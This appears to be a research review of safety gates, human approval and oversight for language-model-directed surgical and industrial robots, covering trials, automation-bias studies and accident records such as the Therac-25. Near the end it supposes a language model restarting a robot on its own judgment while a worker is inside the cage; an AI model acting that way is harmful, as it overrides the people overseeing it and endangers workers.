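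- its request for current was above a set threshold
- it had made the request twice in a row
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed
- the system was armed
- the operator's interlock allowed it

In the three completed operations, the jaws were closed in all 108 recorded samples in which the current was on. Since the gate required closed jaws, this verifies that the gate worked, but it does not show how the policy would have behaved without it. None of the five conditions identifies the tissue between the jaws, so the surgeon remained responsible for identifying it.

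The system also checked that each instrument pivoted at the trocar, the tube through which it enters the abdomen, because an instrument that pivots elsewhere pulls on the abdominal wall. The system would abort if the shaft strayed more than 5 mm from the pivot, but under the policy's control the shaft never strayed more than 0.84 mm. In the fourth rabbit, one robot arm started in an awkward position, and software that enforces joint limits stopped it before the policy could move it. The surgeon finished by hand. That operation counts as a task failure, although the safety function worked as intended. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

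Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of the policy in a simulator before choosing one. Versions that predicted the surgeon's recorded movements more accurately were often less safe when they controlled the instruments. As the researchers let more of one network adapt to the training data, its prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs with a trocar violation rose from 6% to 69%. A developer who judged the versions only by how well they matched the recordings would have picked one of the most dangerous. These results are a strong reason to test an updated planner by letting it control a robot, at least a simulated one, before approving it.

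In other live-animal work in 2026, people still controlled the cutting. Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, reported that surgeons had removed gallbladders from live pigs by remotely operating humanoid robots. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the surgeon's view throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects. Camera control is a sensible first task to automate because a badly chosen view is usually easier to correct than a bad cut.

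### Models trained on surgical recordings

Researchers have also used vision-language-action models to control surgical robots. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest effort so far, GR00T-H, a model trained on data from more than 50 institutions. Most of the 780 hours in the full collection come from operations on human patients, but the tests used silicone pads, training blocks and pork belly.

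On a silicone pad, GR00T-H completed a whole suture in 5 of 20 attempts, while three other models completed none. With GR00T-H, the robot passed the needle between its arms in all 20 attempts, then drove it through the pad in 12.

For the pork belly, Nelson and colleagues divided the suture into 29 steps and tested each one ten times. The average success rate was 64%, higher than the 25% for whole sutures on silicone, but the robot did not have to do the steps in a row. At the two steps where it had to cut the thread, it succeeded in only two and three of ten attempts. If those results were independent, the robot would make both cuts about 6% of the time, even with every other step perfect. GR00T-H has no way to detect or respond to torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves, according to Nelson and colleagues, so a separate runtime monitor would have to do that.

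Two trials in October 2026 applied similar methods to cameras. *EndoVLA-OOV* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steered a flexible endoscope towards targets outside its current view and found 28 of 30 in removed tissue. In *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a policy followed six kinds of request on a model of the body. It succeeded every time on "stop" but only half the time on levelling the horizon. The policy had learned to stop from demonstrations, so a surgeon would still need a stop control that bypasses the policy.

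In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on data from 21 knee replacements. The model directs a bone-cutting robot with three commands, MOVE, ALIGN and CUT, each followed by numbers. ArthroCut is closer to the language-model planners because other software can inspect these commands.

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with probabilities. ArthroCut's software removes forbidden candidates before the model chooses, so the model cannot write CUT until the saw is validly aligned with the planned surface. This technique, called constrained decoding, enforces a rule like the clip rule, but it prevents the model from writing the forbidden command instead of rejecting the command afterwards. The rule still depends on the tracking system, and Lu and colleagues note that ArthroCut is sensitive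 to sensor drift and lost markers. If a marker slips, the software may accept a wrong alignment.

In seven bench tests on artificial bone, the robot made four of the six cuts accurately every time and each of the other two accurately in four tests. The average success rate was 86%, but at most four of the seven tests can have had all six cuts right. When Lu and colleagues removed the imaging and tracking data, success fell sharply. They did not remove the constraint alone, so the results do not show how many premature cuts it prevented.

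### Detecting an ambiguous instruction

None of these checks helps if the surgeon's words fit two different actions. "Clip that one" may be clear to an assistant who can see where the surgeon is looking, but a robot that has only the text can't tell which vessel to clip. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) describes a detector for such instructions.

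Several language-model evaluators, each with a different prompt, judge the same instruction. They look for unclear wording, missing context, uncertainty about the procedure and ambiguities that could be critical. The detector then combines their judgements by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to decide how much doubt to allow. In a simple version with two labels, "clear" and "ambiguous", it works as follows:

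1. People label a set of example instructions, called the calibration set.
2. The evaluators judge each example, and the software calculates a non-conformity score, which is high when the evaluators gave little support to the correct label. If their average support for it was 80%, the score could be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
3. The software sorts the scores and picks a threshold. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th lowest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
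4. For a new instruction, it calculates a score for each label and keeps every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If the evaluators give "clear" 80% support and "ambiguous" 20%, the scores are 0.2 and 0.8. Only "clear" remains, and the command can proceed to the next check. If the support is instead 60% and 40%, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so both labels remain and the robot should ask.

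The method guarantees that the labels it keeps include the correct one at least 90% of the time, provided that new instructions resemble the calibration set. A detector could meet this guarantee by keeping both labels for every instruction, but it would be useless because it would always ask for clarification. The guarantee is also an average over all instructions, so if only one in ten is ambiguous, the detector could mislabel every ambiguous one and still be right 90% of the time. Engineers can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each label, but they then need enough ambiguous examples to calibrate it.

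Davila and colleagues used two small models, Llama 3.2 11B and Gemma 3 12B, to tell ambiguous instructions from unambiguous ones, and report an accuracy above 60%. Guessing would achieve 50% if the two kinds were equally common. Suppose a detector is right 60% of the time on each kind, and a surgeon gives 100 instructions, ten of them ambiguous. The detector would catch six of the ambiguous instructions and miss four. It would also question 36 of the 90 clear ones, so only one in seven of its questions would be necessary.

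That is not good enough for a gate that alone determines whether a surgical robot may move. Surgeons would soon tire of the questions, and four in ten ambiguous instructions would still get through. Larger and newer models may well do better. GPT-4o questioned most of the ambiguous commands in the SafeGate benchmark, but also many of the safe ones. For now, reading every consequential instruction back to the surgeon, with the vessel highlighted on the screen, seems safer than relying on a detector to choose which ones to question.

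### Trials of industrial and laboratory arms

Robot arms have an easier task with rigid objects, such as bottles, because these keep their shape when gripped. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a language-directed UFactory 850 arm with three checks before each movement.

The first check is on the command's format. The language model controls the arm through tool calls, which are requests with named fields. These follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. Each tool's schema specifies which fields a request must contain and what type of value each can hold. If a request to pour leaves out the container, the software can reject it as malformed.

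The other two checks test the trajectory. A camera that measures depth as well as colour supplies a three-dimensional model of the scene. The software calculates whether the arm's joints can follow the proposed trajectory and whether the arm would hit anything in the model. It sends the trajectory to the robot only if it passes both checks.

In ten trials per task, the arm succeeded in up to 80% of attempts at pouring liquids, grains and small solid objects, and in 90% of attempts at picking up an object and placing it. A fixed script did slightly better on the easiest task but succeeded only 10% of the time on the hardest, compared with 60% for the language model. If the script also had ten trials, it succeeded once and the language model six times, a promising difference from a small sample.

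These checks cover the form of the command and the geometry of the path, but not the purpose of the movement. An order to pour bleach into acid can be well formed, within reach and free of collisions. Blocking it would require a rule about chemicals, like those in LabGuard. The collision check also depends on how well the camera detects objects. Moghani and colleagues found ordinary depth cameras less effective than a stereo method for small, reflective surgical objects, and laboratory glassware may cause similar problems.

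*PathFormer* (2025) reports a trial with 60 instructions to pick up and move an object in a cluttered scene. The system checked whether each movement was feasible and whether anything blocked the object, and 90% of the grasps succeeded. Most failures came from hidden or tightly packed objects. The researchers suggest letting the robot act only when its confidence is high enough, so that in some of these cases it would refuse or ask a question instead of failing.

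These arms were tested on benches and in household scenes. A production line would add fast machinery, heavier loads and people who walk past while the arm is moving, so the success rates are weak evidence about the risk of injury in a factory.

### Task success and safety

How a trial defines success determines which dangers can go unnoticed. The table shows some outcomes that could harm a patient but do not count as failures.

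| Trial | What the researchers measured | Possible harm that the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Moghani and colleagues, needle handover | Whether the second arm received the needle | The needle scratches tissue on the way |
| Zargarzadeh and colleagues, simulated suction | Time to remove the blood and distance the tool travelled | The tool presses too hard on tissue |
| Lu and colleagues, bone cutting | Average distance between the actual and planned surfaces | One deep gouge in an otherwise accurate cut |
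| Ng and colleagues, endoscope steering | Whether the endoscope found its target | The endoscope pushes against the stomach wall |

The limit for the bone cuts was an average deviation of 1.5 mm from the plan. A cut could pass with a gouge 6 mm deep across 5% of its surface if the other 95% were 1 mm from the plan, because the average would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25 mm. A safety measure would also include the largest deviation and whether the saw had gone near a ligament or an artery.

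Failures need the same scrutiny. Dropping a needle on a laboratory table delays the trial by a few minutes, but if the robot drops one in a patient's abdomen, the surgeon has to find it. If the robot had refused to attempt the handover, the success rate would have been the same and the patient would have been safer.

Measuring safety alone is just as misleading. In the simulator for the rabbit operations, GR00T-H had trocar violations in 12% of runs, compared with 19% for the policy that Yee and colleagues eventually chose. But none of the 24 saved versions of GR00T-H closed the instrument's jaws on tissue. Yee and colleagues therefore counted a run as successful only if the robot lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed its jaws on the tissue without a trocar violation. The chosen policy met all these conditions in 81% of runs.

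*Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) reports a test that separates dangerous errors from harmless ones. A model writes constraints on how an xArm 7 may move, and a planner looks for a path that satisfies them. If the robot is carrying a full cup, a constraint that allows too much tilt could let the contents spill, while one that allows almost none might leave the planner without a path. The researchers checked whether each set of constraints accepted a recorded successful movement and rejected deliberately bad ones, made by tilting or displacing the end of the arm.

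Every incorrect set was too strict, so the planner found no permitted path and the arm did not move. An ordinary success rate would count these cases the same as spills.

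## Studies of the people who approve and supervise robot actions

In the rabbit operations, a surgeon pressed a key to advance the policy to each new phase. With SRT-H, a person could correct the robot by voice, but the robot continued if nobody spoke. A robot that needs approval waits while the reviewer is distracted or unsure, but one whose supervisor can only veto its actions keeps moving.

### How much time a person has

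| Form of review | What the person sees | Time to decide | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | All the steps, as text or an animation | Seconds or minutes, before anything moves | The robot waits |
| Approving each action | The next command and the current camera picture | A few seconds, many times over | The robot waits |
| Supervising with a veto | The movement itself | Until the tool arrives | The robot continues |

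In the artery example, the tool moves at 10 mm/s and makes contact after 0.5 seconds. Suppose a supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice the problem, decide and press stop. The tool could travel 15 mm in that time, so the supervisor would be too late to prevent contact, but someone who reviews the plan beforehand could prevent it.

Engineers could also slow the robot until a supervisor can keep up. With the same 2 mm margin, 0.1-second system delay and brakes, the tool keeps moving for 1.6 seconds before it starts to brake, and it must stop within a total of 3 mm. That limits it to about 1.8 mm/s, which may be acceptable close to an artery but would make a whole operation very slow. A supervisor whose attention has wandered will need longer than 1.5 seconds to react, which lowers the limit further.

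Approving each action takes time too. If an operation has 200 commands and each approval takes five seconds, the robot spends nearly 17 minutes waiting.

*Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* explains that designers can set the robot's autonomy separately for each task, so one operation can combine these forms. *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay, 2026) describes a small robot that would remove polyps from the uterus or block the fallopian tubes. It would navigate by itself while a physician watched and could pause, redirect or retrieve it. It would need the physician's explicit approval before cutting tissue or releasing an implant. The robot exists only as a concept, but the design sensibly reserves approval for irreversible steps.

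### Checking a registration by eye

A trajectory gate cannot detect an error in its own map, so a person has to confirm that the map fits the patient. Cho and colleagues treat this check as a central problem in their review of surgical oversight, and three of the group's experiments measured how well people do it. In each experiment, software aligned X-ray images with a three-dimensional scan, and participants judged whether the alignment was good enough.

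X-ray images are hard to judge because they are flat. According to *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration*, almost half of the neurosurgeons who treat the spine say they have operated on the wrong vertebra.

In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023) tested 22 people on 12 X-ray images of the pelvis with simulated alignment errors. They compared a neutral display with one that guided the viewer's attention and one that suggested which features should match. People did better than chance with all three. When the same limit on acceptable error applied to every display, the one that suggested matching features had the highest accuracy, at 65.1%. When each display had its own limit, the attention-guiding display had the highest, at 70.4%.

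In *Feeling the Stakes*, Cho, Wu and colleagues tested whether people are more careful when a robot is about to act on their answer. They recruited 21 university volunteers to judge alignments of a single vertebra. After six practice cases in an office, each volunteer judged six more, either in the office or in a mock operating room. There, a robot arm holding a surgical wire imitated an insertion into a draped model whenever the volunteer accepted an alignment. The researchers excluded three people whose answers suggested that they had misunderstood which setting they were in, leaving nine in each group.

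The volunteers in the mock operating room clicked on the display about twice as often as those in the office, rated their decisions as having more impact and reported a larger rise in workload. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 70% in the office. With groups this small, the true effect of the realistic setting could be anywhere from about 14 points lower accuracy to 20 points higher, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit. But accuracy was still poor. The volunteers in the mock operating room misjudged 30% of one kind of alignment (good or bad) and 23% of the other, so they approved at least 23% of the bad ones. The volunteers were 24 years old on average and were not surgeons, who might do better.

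The third experiment gave people a second opinion from software. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to accept alignments with an average error below 2 mm and reject the rest. Five people with an engineering background then judged 12 alignments under each condition. The researchers weighted the results to reflect how often the network was right or wrong on its full test set.

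| Who judged the alignment | Weighted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 54.7 |
| People who saw the network's verdict | 71 |
| People who saw the verdict and an explanation | 68.1 |
| Network alone | 76 |

About 72% of the alignments in the test set were bad, so a person who rejected every one would have scored slightly higher than the engineers did with the network's help. That person would also have prevented every operation, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a safety check. Accepting a bad alignment is more worrying than rejecting a good one. By the researchers' figures, about 45% of the alignments the network accepted were bad, and the engineers often failed to overrule it when it was wrong. With only five participants, the study was too small to settle whether the explanation made any difference.

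### Sharing control and previewing movements

A robot can hand over the parts of a task it is likely to do badly, instead of having a person check everything. *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018) describes an experiment in which STAR, a research robot, cut a pattern in pig fat while blood hid part of the pattern. The researchers measured how well the robot and a human operator each followed the pattern, and used the results to model how much confidence to place in each. Software then used these models to divide control between the two.

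Suppose the robot's confidence is 0.9 where the pattern is visible and 0.3 where blood covers it, while the operator's is 0.7 throughout. The robot would cut the visible part and the operator would cut the rest. In the experiment, sharing control improved cutting accuracy by 6.4% over manual control and reduced the operator's working time to 44%.

The method depends on the robot's confidence being accurate. If the camera software mistakes a fold in the tissue for the pattern, confidence may stay high and the operator may get no request to take over. Axel Krieger, who led the research, told the University of Maryland that the human always remains in ultimate control, but the operator has to notice the mistake before using that control.

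Takeover time also matters, and neither cutting accuracy nor working time measures it. An operator who has been idle must work out where the tool is and what the robot was doing before taking over. Drivers of partly self-driving cars face the same difficulty, and Cho and colleagues suggest that surgical robotics could learn from driver monitoring and gradual handovers. Unlike a car on a motorway, a surgical robot can at many stages hold the tool still until the surgeon is ready.

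Factory robots that work beside people rely less on someone reacting in time. Cho and colleagues describe robots that predict a worker's movements, keep within safety envelopes and adjust how stiffly they respond to contact, without needing the worker to approve each movement. These methods are useful models for surgical robots, but the evidence for them concerns engineering and offers little insight into how well a worker would spot a language model's bad plan.

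Augmented reality can help surgeons review a plan by drawing the robot's intended path over the patient. Cho and colleagues describe a 2022 system that shows the path of a screw into a vertebra and lets the surgeon adjust it during the operation. A 2024 system for drilling the holes for such screws combined augmented reality with force feedback and a model of the surgeon's visual attention. It outperformed both full human control and full robot control, though the comparison does not show how much the augmented reality contributed.

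A preview can also reproduce the error it is supposed to reveal. If the registration is off by 4 mm, an animation in the computer's model of the patient will still look correct. The same path drawn over the real patient may look out of place, which gives the surgeon some chance of noticing the error.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, could make a reviewer approve a bad plan. Most of the evidence involving language models comes from studies of medical diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each received six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for a randomly chosen group. About 70% of the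 physicians consulted it, and NEJM Clinician reports that the group exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training and freedom to ignore the model.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined when physicians defer to a language model. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw the model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

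Physicians gave way far more often when the sources seemed to support the model. Of those who thought no source supported it, 2 of 25 gave way, compared with 15 of 23 who thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign this support at random, and physicians who already leaned towards the model's answer may have been readier to see support for it. Still, a wrong plan with a plausible reference to the patient's scan may be much harder to reject than one with no reference.

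*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a stronger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

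Pathologists in a 2026 trial were much harder to mislead. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 displayed predictions, but only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Both groups had images to examine, so access to the evidence doesn't explain the difference. The mammography suggestions were grades on a scale, which may be harder to reject outright than a wrong diagnosis, though this is a guess. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check.

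These results apply only partly to the operating room. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) calls clinical trials of this kind indirect evidence for surgery because the participants work on written cases and simulated consultations. In one trial the paper describes, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. Surgeons may have that extra time when reviewing a plan, but not while watching a tool approach an artery.

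*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes somewhat closer to surgical conditions because the AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the simulated patient. The researchers saw a sign of overreliance there too. Surgeons can look directly at the tissue, which should help them, but they also have less time and more to attend to. Automation bias is reasonable to expect in the operating room, but the percentages from mammography or dermatology can't be used to estimate its size.

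### Do explanations help?

The evidence on explanations as a remedy is discouraging. In the registration experiment with the neural network, people rated the version with explanations as more trustworthy and helpful but were slightly less accurate with it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

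A useful explanation would give the reviewer something to check. For example, the system could highlight on the live image the vessel it has identified as the artery, so that a surgeon who sees it is the wrong vessel can refuse the plan. The statement "I have identified the artery and will stay clear of it" is reassuring but contains no evidence.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

Suppose 1% of a robot's plans are dangerous, an automatic gate misses 5% of those, and a human reviewer misses 20%. Out of 100,000 plans, 1,000 are dangerous and 50 get past the gate. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the gate's, 10 reach the robot, or 1 in 10,000 plans.

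In practice, the gate and the reviewer may miss the same plans, for instance because both rely on the same wrong map. If the reviewer misses 80% of the 50 dangerous plans that the gate missed, 40 reach the robot, or 4 in 10,000. Testing the reviewer alone would not reveal this, because a reviewer who misses those 40 plans and 160 of the other 950 still misses 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

The results from Chanda and colleagues show how such an overlap could arise. A gate that blocked every wrong answer whose sources did not seem to support it would have stopped 25 of the 48 wrong answers in that group, but physicians had already resisted 23 of those 25. The number of right answers lost would have fallen only from 17 to 15. The physicians' miss rate would have risen from 35% of all 48 errors to 65% of the remaining 23, even though the physicians had not changed.

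A good gate also leaves the reviewer few dangerous plans to find. In the example, if the gate passes every safe plan, the reviewer sees 99,000 safe plans and 50 dangerous ones, about one in 2,000. At 40 plans a day, that is one dangerous plan every 50 working days. Approving plans could easily become a habit. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental workload is high. That finding is not a direct measurement of approval fatigue, but a surgeon who has to answer prompts while operating has a high workload.

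A very cautious reviewer creates a different problem by rejecting safe plans. If the reviewer rejects 5% of them, the team has to deal with 4,950 needless refusals to catch between 10 and 40 dangerous plans.

Reviewers also need enough skill to recognise a bad plan. The experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the beginners. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulated study of breast imaging, found that a higher level of training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09). If robots take over routine cutting, future surgeons may get less of the practice that makes them good reviewers. However, these studies compared people with different amounts of experience and did not follow surgeons to see whether they lost skill.

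### Designs that make a review informative

A surgeon could mark the artery on the live image before seeing the robot's plan, which would give the software an independent position to compare with the plan's. If the two positions disagree, the software should stop the robot and require a fresh check. Only asking the surgeon to reconsider would be weaker, because the dermatology physicians also recorded their own answers first and some still abandoned correct ones.

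The display can also show where the system is unreliable. Cho and colleagues describe a method for showing how confidence in a registration varies across the surgical field, so that a surgeon can trust it near one landmark and check it near another. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial of a similar idea with language models, with a planned enrolment of 50. Physicians see the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, and the trial tests whether these signals reduce acceptance of wrong advice. They could instead increase it if the display shows high confidence in a wrong answer.

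Eye tracking might reveal hasty reviews. Cho, Taylor and Unberath found in *Misjudging the Machine* that people whose eyes fixed on more points made smaller errors when they assessed registrations. This is only a correlation, and a person can look at a bone many times without noticing that it is misaligned.

Hospitals could measure how well reviewers catch errors by mixing faulty plans into simulator sessions. By the 3/n rule, a reviewer who catches all 30 faulty plans in a test could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. The test should include faulty plans that have already passed the automatic gate, because those are the kind reviewers will see in practice.

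### Whether approval should be mandatory

In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery. Of the interviewees, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have a semi-autonomous robot take part in an operation, but this fell to 14% if the robot controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. Nearly all wanted surgeons to keep a high level of control over every part of the process. The ten clinicians and engineers whom İnam and colleagues interviewed also considered physician supervision essential.

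Requiring approval also has practical benefits. A surgeon may know something missing from the software's data, such as that an earlier operation moved a vessel. And because the robot waits for approval, a slow answer delays the procedure rather than letting the tool reach the artery.

Adding a person does not always improve decisions. In the registration experiment, the network alone scored higher than people who saw its verdict. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians working with an AI did better than physicians with conventional resources, but not better than the AI alone.

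This objection is weaker for approval than for diagnosis. A doctor in a diagnostic trial can replace a right answer with a wrong one, but a reviewer who can only accept or refuse a plan cannot make a safe plan dangerous. Refusing or delaying a plan may still harm a patient who is bleeding. The greater danger is that engineers relax the automatic gate because a person will check the plan afterwards. In the example, if the gate's miss rate rose from 5% to 20% and the reviewer still missed 80% of what got through, 16 dangerous plans in every 10,000 plans would reach the robot, compared with 5 under the original gate and no reviewer.

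Mandatory approval therefore makes most sense for a few irreversible steps where the robot can safely wait and the surgeon can check the facts independently. One example is cutting a clipped artery, because the surgeon can look at the clip before approving the cut. Requiring approval for each of 200 small movements would mostly train the surgeon to approve quickly.

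## Accident records and the fail-safe designs that answer them

If the automatic gate and the reviewer both miss a dangerous plan, only the robot's own protective functions can prevent an injury. Engineers learned largely from accidents what those functions must do, and most of those accidents involved machines without AI.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government records.

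An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks, which physically keep a machine from operating unless its parts are in the right position. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software and did not duplicate all of this hardware. The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that contributed to two Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks kept the error from injuring anyone.

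AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It gave a probability of 1 in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, but did not justify the figure. Thousands of hours of use had not exposed the errors, which took effect only if the operator did something within a very short interval. Operators could not catch the errors either, because the intense beam overwhelmed the radiation detectors, which then indicated a low dose.

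After a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave a patient an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, its manufacturer, AECL, blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. AECL changed the switch and claimed the machine was now 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed, and the last involved a different software error from the one behind the two in Tyler, Texas. Leveson and Turner conclude that there is always another bug, so no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe.

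In 1987 the FDA demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable that positioned equipment in the beam. AECL also added a circuit that shuts off the beam after one pulse if the radiation is too strong. Both work regardless of the software error. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, an inspection of two other functions found no faulty path through the code but did not provide high confidence in it, partly because the code was complex. Those functions also received interlocks independent of the computer. A language model has billions of parameters and no code path that an inspector could follow, so the case for independent hardware is stronger.

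### Reports on surgical robots

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Surgeons control these robots directly, so the malfunctions were in the machinery and its conventional software, not in a planner.

In 1,078 reports, an instrument did something unintended, such as moving without a command or failing to respond to one. These reports included 52 injuries and two deaths. Another 536 reports concerned system errors, after which the robot typically put itself into a safe state. The surgical team restarted the system in 43% of these cases, switched to another surgical technique in 62% and postponed the operation in 25%, with some teams doing more than one of these. A protective stop can therefore end the robot's part in an operation,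 and the patient may need a different operation from the one planned.

In a newer analysis, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, Hsieh and Huang (2025) found 66,651 reports for an estimated 15.9 million operations between January 2015 and June 2025. There were 55.2 reports of injury and 3.1 of death per 100,000 operations, compared with the combined rate of 83.4 that Alemzadeh and colleagues had found for the years from 2007. Changes in reporting habits can affect these figures as much as changes in safety, so the lower rate may not mean that surgery became safer. In the earlier data, total reports rose from about 550 per 100,000 operations to about 1,000 in 2013, after the manufacturer changed its reporting practices and robotic surgery attracted bad publicity, while reported injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly constant.

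A da Vinci recall shows that a test can detect a fault without keeping the faulty part out of use. In November 2025 the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, told hospitals to stop using certain systems. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), a software error had allowed instrument arms to remain in clinical use after they failed a test for bent drive screws, and the test did not alert service technicians to the result. A safer design keeps the robot disabled until it receives a pass, so that a lost result has the same effect as a failed test.

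### The TruDi navigation system

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of AI-enabled medical devices, available in full from Tuoi Tre News under the title *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Much of it concerns the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The surgeon moves the instruments by hand.

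In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. In the roughly three years that TruDi was on the market without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since AI was added, the FDA has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

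Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits, and Reuters could not verify them.

The increase in reports is weak evidence against the AI, because nobody has published how many operations used TruDi before and after the change. Lawsuits and publicity may also have prompted more reports. But a robot could plausibly have the alleged fault. It resembles the map errors in the artery example, which a trajectory gate cannot catch.

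Reuters also found 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed only one of these events and that no patient was harmed. Another report claimed that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, had mislabeled parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate any safety issue. The reports alone are not enough to determine who is right in either case.

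### Deaths and injuries around industrial robots

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the worker. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again.

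Most injuries are far less serious. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved at most seven days off work. About three quarters involved robot arms in a workspace shared with people. Annual claims fell by about half over the period, but the researchers did not adjust for the number of robots in use, so the risk per robot may have changed by a different amount.

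For workers doing maintenance, Layne recommends shutting off all power and locking it off. The lock has to be physical, because telling a language model to wait does not protect the person inside the cage if the model can still restart the robot, for example after concluding that a jam is clear.

### What accident reports can't show

Calculating a risk rate requires a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, such as operations or hours worked near a robot. Accident databases contain only the count, which is uncertain. For the keyword "robot", the *Accident Search Results* from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, include a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024, but also an employee who died of natural causes. Layne checked each case by hand to exclude such entries, but could not find deaths whose descriptions lacked the search keywords.

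Alemzadeh and colleagues also found that the reports on most of the surgical deaths contained little or no information about what had happened. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and it warns that a report alone cannot establish blame.

None of these studies recorded whether a language model had chosen the movement. Layne's data end in 2017, before language-model planners existed. According to the health department, the FDA had not authorised any device with generative AI by September 2026. The lack of reported deaths from these planners is therefore no evidence that they are safe.

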